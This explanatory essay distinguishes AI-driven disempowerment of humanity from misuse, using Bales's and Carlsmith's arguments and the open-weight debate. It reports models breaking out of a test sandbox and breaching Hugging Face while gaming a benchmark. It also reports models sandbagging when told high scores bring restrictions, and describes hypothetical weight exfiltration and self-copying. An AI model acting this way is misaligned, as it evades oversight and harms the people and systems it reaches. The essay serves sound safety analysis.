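# Human disempowerment by strong AI: how it differs from misuse, and what it means for open and decentralised deployment

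## The question and the background it needs

Disempowerment of humanity by artificial intelligence is a hypothesised outcome in which humans as a whole suffer a lasting loss of the ability to steer what happens to them. The concern is about strong AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work by which people gain and keep power, at or above the level of skilled humans. Strong AI in this sense need not be conscious. Disempowerment differs from misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately directs an AI system to cause, as when a terrorist gets a chatbot to help with a pathogen. Researchers who take the risk of disempowerment seriously think humanity could lose its power even if every developer and user meant well.

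The difference between misuse and disempowerment matters to developers and governments, who already have to decide whether powerful models should be published. A company can keep a model on its own computers and sell access, or it can publish the model for anyone to download. Much of the argument over publishing concerns misuse. Advocates of publishing answer that criminals can get similar help elsewhere, or that open models will help defenders more than attackers. Even if those answers are right, they may not cover disempowerment, which strong AI might cause without anyone intending it. Someone would still have to work out whether openness makes that outcome more likely, less likely or neither.

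Documents on AI safety tend to keep the two subjects apart. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses open models under the heading of misuse. It has a separate heading for loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and there the concern is with companies that use AI to automate their own safety work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, go further. Their framework, a joint product of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, covers misuse and accidents from open models and deliberately leaves loss of control out of its list of risks. The stated reason is that no substantial evidence shows open release making loss of control worse than proprietary release does, and they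 undertake to add it if such evidence appears. (The red lines at which the framework would suspend a release, which it borrows from a companion document, do include loss of control.)

### Weights and fine-tuning

Developers choose whether to publish a model's weights. Today's leading models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the network processes an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The trained weights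 are a long list of numbers, and anyone with that list and suitable hardware can run the model. The hardware ranges from a personal device for the smallest models to racks of specialised machines for the largest.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples. It adjusts the same weights at a small fraction of the original cost. A medical firm might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, and a university might fine-tune one on a language that the big developers neglect. Developers also use fine-tuning to add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon.

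These refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a person who can change the weights can remove the refusals. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and Tse and colleagues point out that an attacker can prompt the model to write those examples. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

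Other protections last longer. If the developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model never learns it, so there is no suppressed knowledge for a later user to recover. The *International AI Safety Report* says that such filtering prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers add after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it during use.

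An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because most releases omit the training data and training code that outsiders would need to rebuild them from scratch.

### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model runs on machines that the developer owns or rents. Users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface, and receive only the model's answers. This gives the developer three powers.

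A developer that keeps its model's weights private can monitor how people use the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut the accounts of people who send them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The developer can also fix a flaw for every user at once, or withdraw the model altogether. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to one of them, Claude Fable 5. A day later Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* recounts. Z.ai could not suspend GLM-5.2 in the same way, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running it.

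The developer loses all three when people download the model. Copies run without its filters on machines it cannot see, and a repair helps only those who choose to install it. Sites that host model files, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a file down, which will stop many casual users but does not affect copies already on private disks. Opening a model is therefore irreversible, whereas a company that keeps its model closed can still open it later.

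Hosted and open models differ less sharply in practice than this suggests. Users of hosted models sometimes get past the safeguards by rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocent-looking pieces, and some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can also override its guardrails. Not everyone can modify the biggest open models, because retraining one takes serious computing power and skill. But one well-equipped team can strip the safeguards from a large model and post the result for everyone else to download.

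### A scale of deployment

The *International AI Safety Report* divides model openness into seven levels, from a model that nobody outside the company can access to one whose weights, data and code are all free to use and share. Four positions on this scale matter most for questions about who can stop a model.

The most controlled of the four is ordinary hosted access, the way most people use Claude or ChatGPT. Vetted or staged access, in which the developer picks the users, is the next most controlled. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets approved organisations use the company's cybersecurity models early, to find and fix flaws, without receiving the weights. A staged release can also end with the weights being published. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 first to selected security partners for testing in controlled settings, then offered it more widely as a hosted service. It published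 the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, and until then it could have decided to withhold them.

After that step GLM-5.3 became an example of the third position, open weights, where every downloader holds a complete copy.

The fourth is a network in which no participant holds the whole model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposed it as an alternative to both company hosting and open weights. Many contributors train a model together, each handling a part, and the design prevents anyone from extracting the whole. Agora, from Long's company Pluralis Research, is a working system of a more modest kind. It trains language models over the internet by having each device host one stage of the model, with several devices duplicating each stage so that any of them can drop out. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* lists public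 training runs of models with 8 billion parameters in May 2026 and 13 billion in September. These models are small compared with frontier models, which Long put at over 100 billion parameters in 2024.

Open weights and ownerless networks are both forms of decentralised deployment, which means running AI where no single party can monitor, change or stop all copies. Open access, a related idea, means that the general public can use and adapt a capable model without a gatekeeper's continuing permission. A hosted service doesn't qualify, even if it is cheap and has millions of users, because the company can withdraw access.

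### Where things stand in late 2026

AI agents, which are models given tools to carry out tasks and not just answer questions, now finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR rates each task by how long a human expert needs to do it, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for its successor, released two and a half months later. The second figure is rough (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the model properly. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

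In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Progress is uneven, and models do best where a computer can check the result. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). How close these models are to strong AI depends a good deal on how well they do work that a computer can't check, because gaining and keeping power takes judgement as well as code.

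The strongest models are closed, and the best open-weight ones trail them by months. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese; Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The release of Kimi K3, which came near the performance of leading American models, set off a policy dispute in July 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). On July 24, dozens of technology companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and replied three days later that it had never sought a ban and wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The debate continued in November, when Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight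 models would look like and whether anyone could carry it out.

The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are out, and Anthropic makes the same point. Anthropic's reply also mentions that powerful models may have serious alignment problems, which is a different kind of danger from the cyberattacks and biological attacks that take up most of the discussion.

### Misalignment

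An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Having an aim here means acting to bring about some result, and implies nothing about what, if anything, goes on inside the system.

An experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report* shows how this can happen. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate well, but it had learned the wrong goal. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same rewards throughout training, so the training could not favour one over the other. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The developers could not detect the mistake by watching the agent succeed, and saw it only when conditions changed.

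Misalignment can also start with the reward itself, a problem called goal misspecification. Developers can only reward what they can measure, which may be a poor stand-in for what they want. In another experiment in the same report, people gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The systems became better at convincing those people that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Neither experiment involved a malicious user, so better screening of users would not have prevented either result.

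Similar unintended behaviour has since had effects outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and breached Hugging Face's production systems. They did so while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company turned to open models that it could run itself.

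An incident like that is still far from loss of control as defined above. The *International AI Safety Report* argues that loss of control would require AI systems with much greater abilities than the ones it examined, a propensity to use those abilities against human oversight, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity.

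## What disempowerment of humanity means, and how it differs from misuse

"Disempowerment" describes what has happened to people, whereas "loss of control" describes what has happened to an AI system. The term "disempowerment" is vague unless we specify what kind of power people have lost. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales tries to specify this. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a great deal of power, and asks whether humans would then lose theirs.

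### Power over people and power to act

Bales thinks one party can gain power without another losing it, because there are two kinds of power. Power over a person ("power-over") is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power to act ("power-to") is the capacity to do a wide range of things. Power over others requires someone to be subject to it, but a person can gain power to act without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, and the patients can do more as well.

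The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that power helps with almost any aim. Here "power" means power to act, so AI systems could in principle become very powerful without humans losing anything. Bales describes three ways humans could be disempowered. The first is domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans. (A basketball coach decides how the players train and where they play, but doesn't dominate them, because they consent and the decisions are for their good.) The second is incapacitation, in which humans lose the capacity to feed and house themselves, form relationships and build good lives. The third is disenfranchisement, in which humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

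Humans could lose one of these kinds of power and keep another. Suppose an AI system grows rich and hires people to do what it needs. It has power over its employees, yet they may live as well as before, or better. To protect itself from them, it might only have to restrict their access to a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. Conversely, an AI system that takes up most of the land, energy and raw materials could leave people unable to support themselves without giving anyone an order.

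Bales considers a case in which humanity keeps the Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. These humans run their own affairs and live well, but have no say over what happens elsewhere. Bales isn't sure whether to call them disempowered. If disempowerment means losing the ability to steer what happens to *them*, the answer depends on why they still have the Earth. If they have weapons that deter the AI systems from attacking, they have kept real power. If the AI systems are choosing to leave them alone, they haven't, because the systems could change course.

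How much humans would lose also depends on what the AI systems are trying to do. A stock-trading system whose only goal is to give advice on one trade in the next minute needs few resources. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or scale, could always use more resources and might try to prevent even slight human interference. Bales calls the second kind of goal "broadly scoped" and thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will have such goals.

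An AI system that is too weak can't gain power over humans, and one that is strong enough may have no reason to, because it doesn't need human labour and angry humans can't harm it. Domination makes most sense for systems between these extremes, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, which may not exist. Even in that zone, trade might get an AI system what it wants at less risk than force. Incapacitation doesn't depend on any of this, since a system that wants the resources can take them whether or not it cares what humans do.

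Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly plausible if AI systems are far more capable than humans and have goals without limits, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. Anyone arguing from power-seeking has to address this judgement of likelihood. The analysis is useful even to someone who rejects that judgement, because it shows that people can be comfortable and still disempowered, and that evidence of AI systems gaining power isn't by itself evidence of humans losing it.

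### All of humanity, and for good

On Bales's account, humanity is not disenfranchised as long as humans play a central part in shaping civilisation. A single human dictator would meet this condition, even if billions of other people had no say at all.

Power concentration means that a small group gains lasting dominance over everyone else. In disempowerment of humanity, everyone loses power, including any would-be dictator. The difference may be slight for people living under a dictator, but the two situations have different causes and remedies. A dictator has rivals, grows old and can lose a war to other humans. Preventing a dictatorship means stopping particular people from taking power, which would do nothing about AI systems that nobody is directing.

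To count as disempowerment, the loss of control also has to last. If a faulty AI system shuts down a country's electricity for a week, people lose a good deal of control but then regain it. No particular number of years makes a loss lasting, so it may be better to ask how hard the loss is to undo. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) takes this approach, defining loss of control to include only cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible".

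Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. In the first, governments can still respond, for instance by shutting down data centres, networks or even power stations, and accepting the harm to everyone who depends on them. In the second, a response plan is useless and only earlier preparation could have helped. Gruetzemacher adds that the impossible cases need not end in extinction, though their outcome would be permanent. Disempowerment of humanity clearly includes the impossible cases, but it includes an extremely costly one only if people prove unable or unwilling to bear the harm of regaining control.

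Still, loss of control and disempowerment can each happen without the other. If an AI system copied itself onto thousands of private computers and funded itself through small frauds, and removing it were expensive enough, it would meet the definition of loss of control, while governments, firms and armies carried on much as before. Humanity could also be disempowered without any AI system escaping human control, if people came to rely on AI for so many decisions that they could no longer take back control of them. Bengio and colleagues call this *passive* loss of control and focus mostly on *active* cases, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. Gruetzemacher's definition covers both. Its "adversarial" kind involves an AI system working against human control, while its "accidental" kind includes gradual disempowerment and groups of AI systems that interact too fast for anyone to intervene.

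Gruetzemacher notes that researchers haven't settled on a definition of loss of control, so two people who disagree about whether it is likely may be talking about different events.

### Sorting risks by cause

Disempowerment is an outcome that misuse could cause, though misuse can also cause smaller harms. A person who hated humanity enough might use AI to disempower it on purpose. The important question for policy is whether disempowerment requires such a person.

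By 2019 most discussions of AI risk recognised two causes of harm, misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this left out a third, structural cause: technology can change people's incentives so that even sensible, well-meaning people do dangerous things. Their example is the European railways before the First World War, which worked as designed and which nobody was misusing. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a general war, though others disagree.

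They also showed that an apparent accident can have structural causes. The Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to stop, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they worried that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was considering cutting the project.

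Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accidents and structural risks by asking whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. For misuse, it is the malicious person's, and for an accident, it is that of an engineer who could have been more careful. A structural risk would remain about as large if any one person behaved differently, because someone else in the same position would do much the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

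*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a decision tree to classify AI harms on the scale of a whole society. The tree first separates technology created by an identifiable group from technology that came from many creators with nobody in charge. If there was an identifiable group, the harm is classified by whether that group expected a major effect, expected harm, or intended harm. Only intended harm counts as weaponising AI, and the tree divides it into harm by criminals and harm by states. The other four types are unintended: responsibility is spread too thinly for anyone to act on it, the effects are bigger than the creators expected, the effects are worse than they expected, or the creators know about the damage and carry on because it is a side effect of something profitable.

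Critch and Russell tell a story about a "production web" to show how the first of these could disempower all of humanity. Companies buy software to help their managers, then find that it can replace the managers. The firms that automate most are faster and cheaper, so the others copy them or go out of business. Living standards rise almost everywhere, while automated firms in mining, building, transport and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until together they can operate without human input. These firms have learned by imitating business executives to pursue some mixture of profit, size and market share. By the time people realise that the firms' aims don't include keeping humans alive, people depend on the firms for basic needs and can't agree on how to stop them.

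The story has no villain, and every early step benefits someone. But it is fiction, and shows only that disempowerment of this kind is conceivable. A sceptic could ask why owners, customers and governments would fail to act for so long, which is a question for the argument from gradual replacement.

Critch and Russell's tree has a weakness with models that strangers can download, because its questions are about the technology's *creators*. If a terrorist uses a model that a well-meaning company published, the creators intended no harm, so the case would seem to fall under effects bigger than expected, along with leaks and surprisingly addictive apps. Sorting such cases properly requires asking about the intentions of everyone who uses or alters the model.

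More recent schemes treat misalignment as a separate category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, covers four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In both misalignment and mistakes, an AI system does harm that its developer didn't intend. The difference is whether the system "knew" it was doing harm, in a broad sense that doesn't imply consciousness. An AI agent that overloads a power line because it had no information about overdue maintenance has made a mistake. An agent that gives its overseers a convincing answer despite having information that the answer is wrong is misaligned.

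Their definition of misuse is narrower than the ordinary one, since it covers only users who act against the developer's wishes. If a developer ordered its own model to help it seize power, that wouldn't count, though it is plainly misuse in the ordinary sense.

There are many other ways to divide the subject. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists about ten, including one that separates sudden catastrophes from those that build up gradually. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered 1,725 risks from 74 documents and recorded the cause that each document gave. The documents attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and presented 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. These figures measure what people have written about, not how likely the risks are, but they do show that researchers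 worry about much more than misuse. Only 7% of the documents covered risks from many AI systems interacting, the category that includes scenarios like the production web.

### Removing everyone who means harm

To test whether misuse is essential to an outcome, we can ask whether it would still happen if nobody intended harm.

One test for misuse is to imagine the same scenario without anyone who intends harm. Ambitious executives, careless engineers and governments in a hurry remain, but anyone who means to take power from others against their will is removed, even if they sincerely believe it is for the best. The scenario is misuse if the outcome would no longer happen. If it would still happen, the cause must be something else, such as misalignment, an accident or competition. The test doesn't show whether the outcome is disempowerment of humanity, which depends on how many people lose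 power and for how long.

The clearest case of misuse is a terrorist who gets a model to help with a weapon, because there would be no attack without the terrorist. Even a terrible attack would probably not disempower humanity, because the survivors would still be in control of society.

Next, suppose that a small clique rules the world through AI systems that obey its orders. This is also misuse, because the harm depends on the clique giving those orders, and the result is power concentration. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that this case, unlike most AI disasters, requires the technology to work, since nobody can use AI to set up a dictatorship unless it reliably does what its operators want. A misaligned system would be useless to the clique, and possibly as dangerous to it as to everyone else.

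The third case is a user who strips the safeguards from a powerful model for fun, sets it running and then can't stop it. The user was reckless and may have broken the developer's rules and the law, but didn't intend any harm. Nobody directed the AI system to do what it did next, although it is natural to call the case misuse because the user removed the safeguards deliberately. Whether the result is disempowerment depends on how capable the system is and whether others can contain it.

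A company that fine-tunes a model for its own business can weaken the model's safety training without noticing, as researchers have found. Nobody involved has malicious intent at this point, and whether the mistake leads to misuse depends on what happens next. If a criminal finds the model and uses it to plan an attack, the case is misuse, because removing the criminal would prevent the harm. Removing criminals would make no difference if the model instead started pursuing aims that nobody gave it.

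In the fifth case, an AI guardian looks after humanity kindly and well, and nobody can overrule it. Again there is no one to remove. People are healthy and free to live as they like, so they haven't suffered incapacitation in Bales's sense. It is less clear whether they suffer domination. Bales discusses one view on which power over people is acceptable if it is used for their benefit, and the guardian might meet that standard. On another view, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, the guardian dominates people if it *could* impose its will illegitimately, even if it never does. The basketball coach example doesn't help defend the guardian here, because players, unlike people under the guardian, can quit the team.

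If the guardian makes the big decisions and humans can't change them, humans have certainly lost the ability to steer. That is disempowerment of humanity, even if everyone is happy with it. Bales deliberately leaves open whether disempowerment is always bad, and some people might gladly accept this version. They would be betting that the guardian's judgement stays good, with no way to correct it if it doesn't.

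Finally, people might freely hand over every decision to AI, one at a time, because it decides better than they do. This isn't misuse, because nobody means any harm, and it isn't disempowerment as long as people can take the decisions back. But they may gradually lose the ability to do so. Critch and Russell mention ants that feed on acacia trees, eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees. There is some early evidence of a milder effect in people. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided a few months after they began using AI support. That is far less serious than losing the ability to run a society, and people can relearn a skill. Delegation would become disempowerment once people could no longer reverse it, and they might not notice when that happened.

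The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face caused harm without a malicious person behind it. The OpenAI models that broke in were pursuing what OpenAI (2026) called "a rather narrow testing goal". According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

This incident involved no malicious people, but it was nowhere near disempowerment. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials, with no sign of tampering with public models. The company detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased prototype that had taken part. Humanity as a whole lost no ability to steer anything. The two companies also regained control without unbearable losses,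 so the breach doesn't meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control either. It shows that AI systems can do serious damage that nobody asked for, but not that they could keep people from stopping it.

### What the distinction changes in practice

The cause of a risk determines whom a government can usefully threaten. Prison may deter a terrorist, or at least the terrorist's suppliers. Fines and lawsuits can make a careless company more careful, and might have deterred the user who removed safeguards for fun. They will do much less about the well-meaning fine-tuner, who doesn't know there is a risk. In a structural case, punishing one firm for automating too fast may only send its customers to a competitor. Such firms need rules that bind all of them at once, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that this is hardest between countries, because no authority sits above them.

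It is unclear whether anything could deter an AI system, but Gruetzemacher thinks visible preparations to contain a rogue system might. For example, if societies gave humans physical control over the electricity supply, an AI system would be less certain of its chances of a takeover. This assumes that the system plans ahead and takes such risks into account, and a system that does so is also the most likely to look for ways round the preparations.

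The safeguards also differ. Shah and colleagues would counter misuse by keeping dangerous abilities away from bad actors, through refusals, monitoring, vetted access and protection of the weights from theft. To counter misalignment, they would first try to train a model that doesn't pursue the wrong goals, using AI to help humans check its work. In case that fails, they would also limit what the model can reach and monitor what it does, as an employer might with an employee who could be disloyal.

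Some safeguards against misuse and misalignment have the same name but different targets. Monitoring, for example, can mean watching for a dangerous user or for a dangerous model. A model that refuses every terrorist's request might still pursue an aim of its own, and checking users' identities would not prevent that. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because these often need new norms or institutions that a single developer can't supply.

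A safeguard against one danger can increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by making AI systems more obedient. They don't think this is inevitable, and believe that some approaches could reduce misalignment without helping would-be dictators. Still, anyone who treats "AI safety" as a single quantity will miss this trade-off.

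Gruetzemacher makes a similar distinction about emergencies. If AI systems are interacting in a harmful way that none of them is aiming at, an automatic cut-out like those that halt trading on stock exchanges may be enough, because the harm stops once the systems are disconnected. If an AI system is actively resisting control, it will adapt to whatever people try, so they need a series of increasingly drastic measures and have to make sure the system is gone before they switch everything back on.

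Perhaps the biggest difference is in what counts as evidence. A developer can test whether people could misuse a model by trying to misuse it. If experts with inside knowledge and plenty of time can't get it to help with a dangerous task, a terrorist probably can't either. This method works because the model isn't trying to influence the result, but a misaligned model might be. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards, and the developer has to show either that the model isn't inclined to cause harm or that it couldn't if it tried.

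Testing one model cannot reveal a structural risk, however honestly the model behaves. Every product in Critch and Russell's production web might pass inspection. The evidence would have to come from the economy and politics as a whole, for instance from how many important decisions people could still reverse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore want the work to include historians and social scientists, who have long studied how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them.

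The same difference matters in the debate over open models. When Nvidia defended them in July 2026, it conceded that people could misuse them but said such risks were "not unique to open systems", according to Axios. Nvidia was responding to concerns about misuse, whereas Anthropic's objection that released weights can't be recalled applies even if nobody intends harm.

### Where the line blurs

Plenty of people neither mean harm nor mean well. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, a company's software learns to win users by causing them problems that only the company can solve. Some employees object, but the company keeps putting off changes to a profitable product. Because the company doesn't aim to cause harm, it remains in the story when the malicious people are removed, and the test groups it with the innocent fine-tuner. Yet the company would be much easier to deter, because it knows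 what it is doing. The test helps establish whether malice is necessary, but it is a poor way to decide who is to blame.

Misuse and misalignment can also combine, as in Shah and colleagues' example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights. This plan fails without the criminal, but the system might hire someone else or fool an honest person. The test therefore gives a clear answer for one detailed scenario, but for a whole class of scenarios it may only show that malicious people make the outcome easier to bring about. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also describes the reverse, chains of events in which misuse makes misalignment possible. The Hugging Face breach had more than one cause too. The models did something OpenAI hadn't intended, but OpenAI had deliberately relaxed their safeguards for testing.

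Misuse and misalignment can look the same from outside. Hugging Face reported the breach to the police before it knew who was responsible, and five days passed between its public disclosure and OpenAI's. If OpenAI had not come forward, outsiders might well have blamed criminals using AI. Investigators who assume there must be a human culprit will tend to undercount harm without one, which makes it harder to learn from incidents.

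People can undermine human control for different reasons. Bengio and colleagues consider people who might deliberately direct an AI system to do so. Some could be malicious. Others might believe that the world would be better with humans less in charge, or might have grown attached to an AI system and want to free it for ethical reasons. If they all released the same system, the result would be the same, but a government that screened people for hostile intent would miss those who acted out of affection.

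Fear of malice can also lead countries to hand control to AI when none of them is malicious. A country may let AI make military decisions because it suspects that its rivals will do the same, and that their machines will react faster than its own officers. Even if all the rivals are peaceful, they may keep doing this because none of them can see the others' plans. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how a similar fear could push purely defensive states towards nuclear war, if AI made them doubt that their weapons would survive a first strike.

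The clique may be the hardest case to classify. Rulers who replace their soldiers, police and officials with obedient AI no longer need other humans to cooperate, but they also have nobody left who could help them if the AI stopped obeying. They would then lose power along with everyone else, and power concentration would become disempowerment of humanity. Removing the clique would prevent this particular disaster, but the AI would still have the flaw that made it stop obeying, and people with better intentions might have trusted it just as much.

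## The argument from power-seeking AI

If AI systems began to seek power for aims nobody meant them to have, humanity as a whole might lose its power with no clique or criminal involved. Power-seeking here means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence because they help achieve an aim. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review this as one of two influential arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.

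In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises and gives a probability for each, so that people who disagree can say exactly where.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and would model the world well enough to predict what would follow from gaining power over people. They differ slightly from strong AI, because a strong AI that worked without planning would fall outside the argument. Carlsmith gives the premise a 65% probability, based mainly on forecasts of AI progress.

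The second premise is that people will have strong incentives to build these systems. Carlsmith gives this 80%, because planning and understanding the world well seem useful for many jobs. Most of the remaining 20% is for the possibility that collections of narrower tools could do the same work.

The third premise is that it will be much harder to build a system that won't seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually meets than to build one that will, but that looks good enough to deploy anyway. With current methods, developers search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, without directly choosing its objectives or fully understanding them. Even so, Carlsmith puts this premise at only 40%. Training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems. A system would also need a fairly specific set of incentives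 to hide its aims until after deployment.

The fourth premise is that, if alignment is that hard, some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause at least a trillion dollars of damage in total, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gives this a 65% probability. Smaller failures would probably have warned people by then, and companies have strong reasons to avoid a loss of this size. But some developers will be less careful than others, and their competitors will feel pressure to keep up.

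The fifth premise is that the power-seeking then grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity. Carlsmith counts the combined effect of all the systems, so no single one has to take over. A trillion dollars of damage would still leave humanity far from disempowered, but a world that has let things get that bad may not recover. Carlsmith gives this premise a probability of 40%.

Carlsmith gives 95% to the last premise, that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He doesn't assume that humans should keep power for ever, and thinks they might one day choose to share it with AI systems. He wants to avoid AI systems forcing that on people who haven't chosen it. Someone who rejects this premise can still accept the first five, which are all that disempowerment requires.

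### Multiplying the premises

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability of all six together.

| Premise | Probability, if the earlier ones hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder than building something that merely looks deployable | 40% | 20.8% |
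| 4. Some deployed systems seek power with high impact | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This scales to the disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Disempowerment is a catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, to which Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10% without changing the six original figures. Faster progress in AI could account for much of that rise, but even if we treat the first two premises as certain, the other four multiply to only 9.9%. Companies now sell agents that plan and act for hours, so the second premise looks much more likely to be true than it did in 2021. The size of the risk therefore depends mostly on how hard alignment is and on whether failures would spread.

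Carlsmith wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which he later left to work at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future. This claim is broader than the report's because it has no deadline and isn't limited to power-seeking, so it can't be read as an update to the report's estimate.

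Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the exact number. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and more extreme values for the premises gave anything from about 1% to 40%. In the discussion under Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Rob Bensinger pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which struck him as far too confident. He suspected that the estimate came from a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which splitting a claim into many steps makes it look unlikely.

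Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can understate the risk in several ways. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they judge a later one. A world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI systems probably has weak institutions, which makes the next step likelier there than it seems today. Someone who ignores such connections and gives two premises 50% each will get 25%, when the right answer could be as high as 50%. Most people are also reluctant to say 99% about anything, so every extra premise lowers the product. Six premises at 90% give 53%, and six at 80% give 26%. Finally, the disaster could happen even if one of the premises is false, for instance if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity rather than because of a strong incentive. Carlsmith replied that he didn't think such cases made up more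 than about half the risk.

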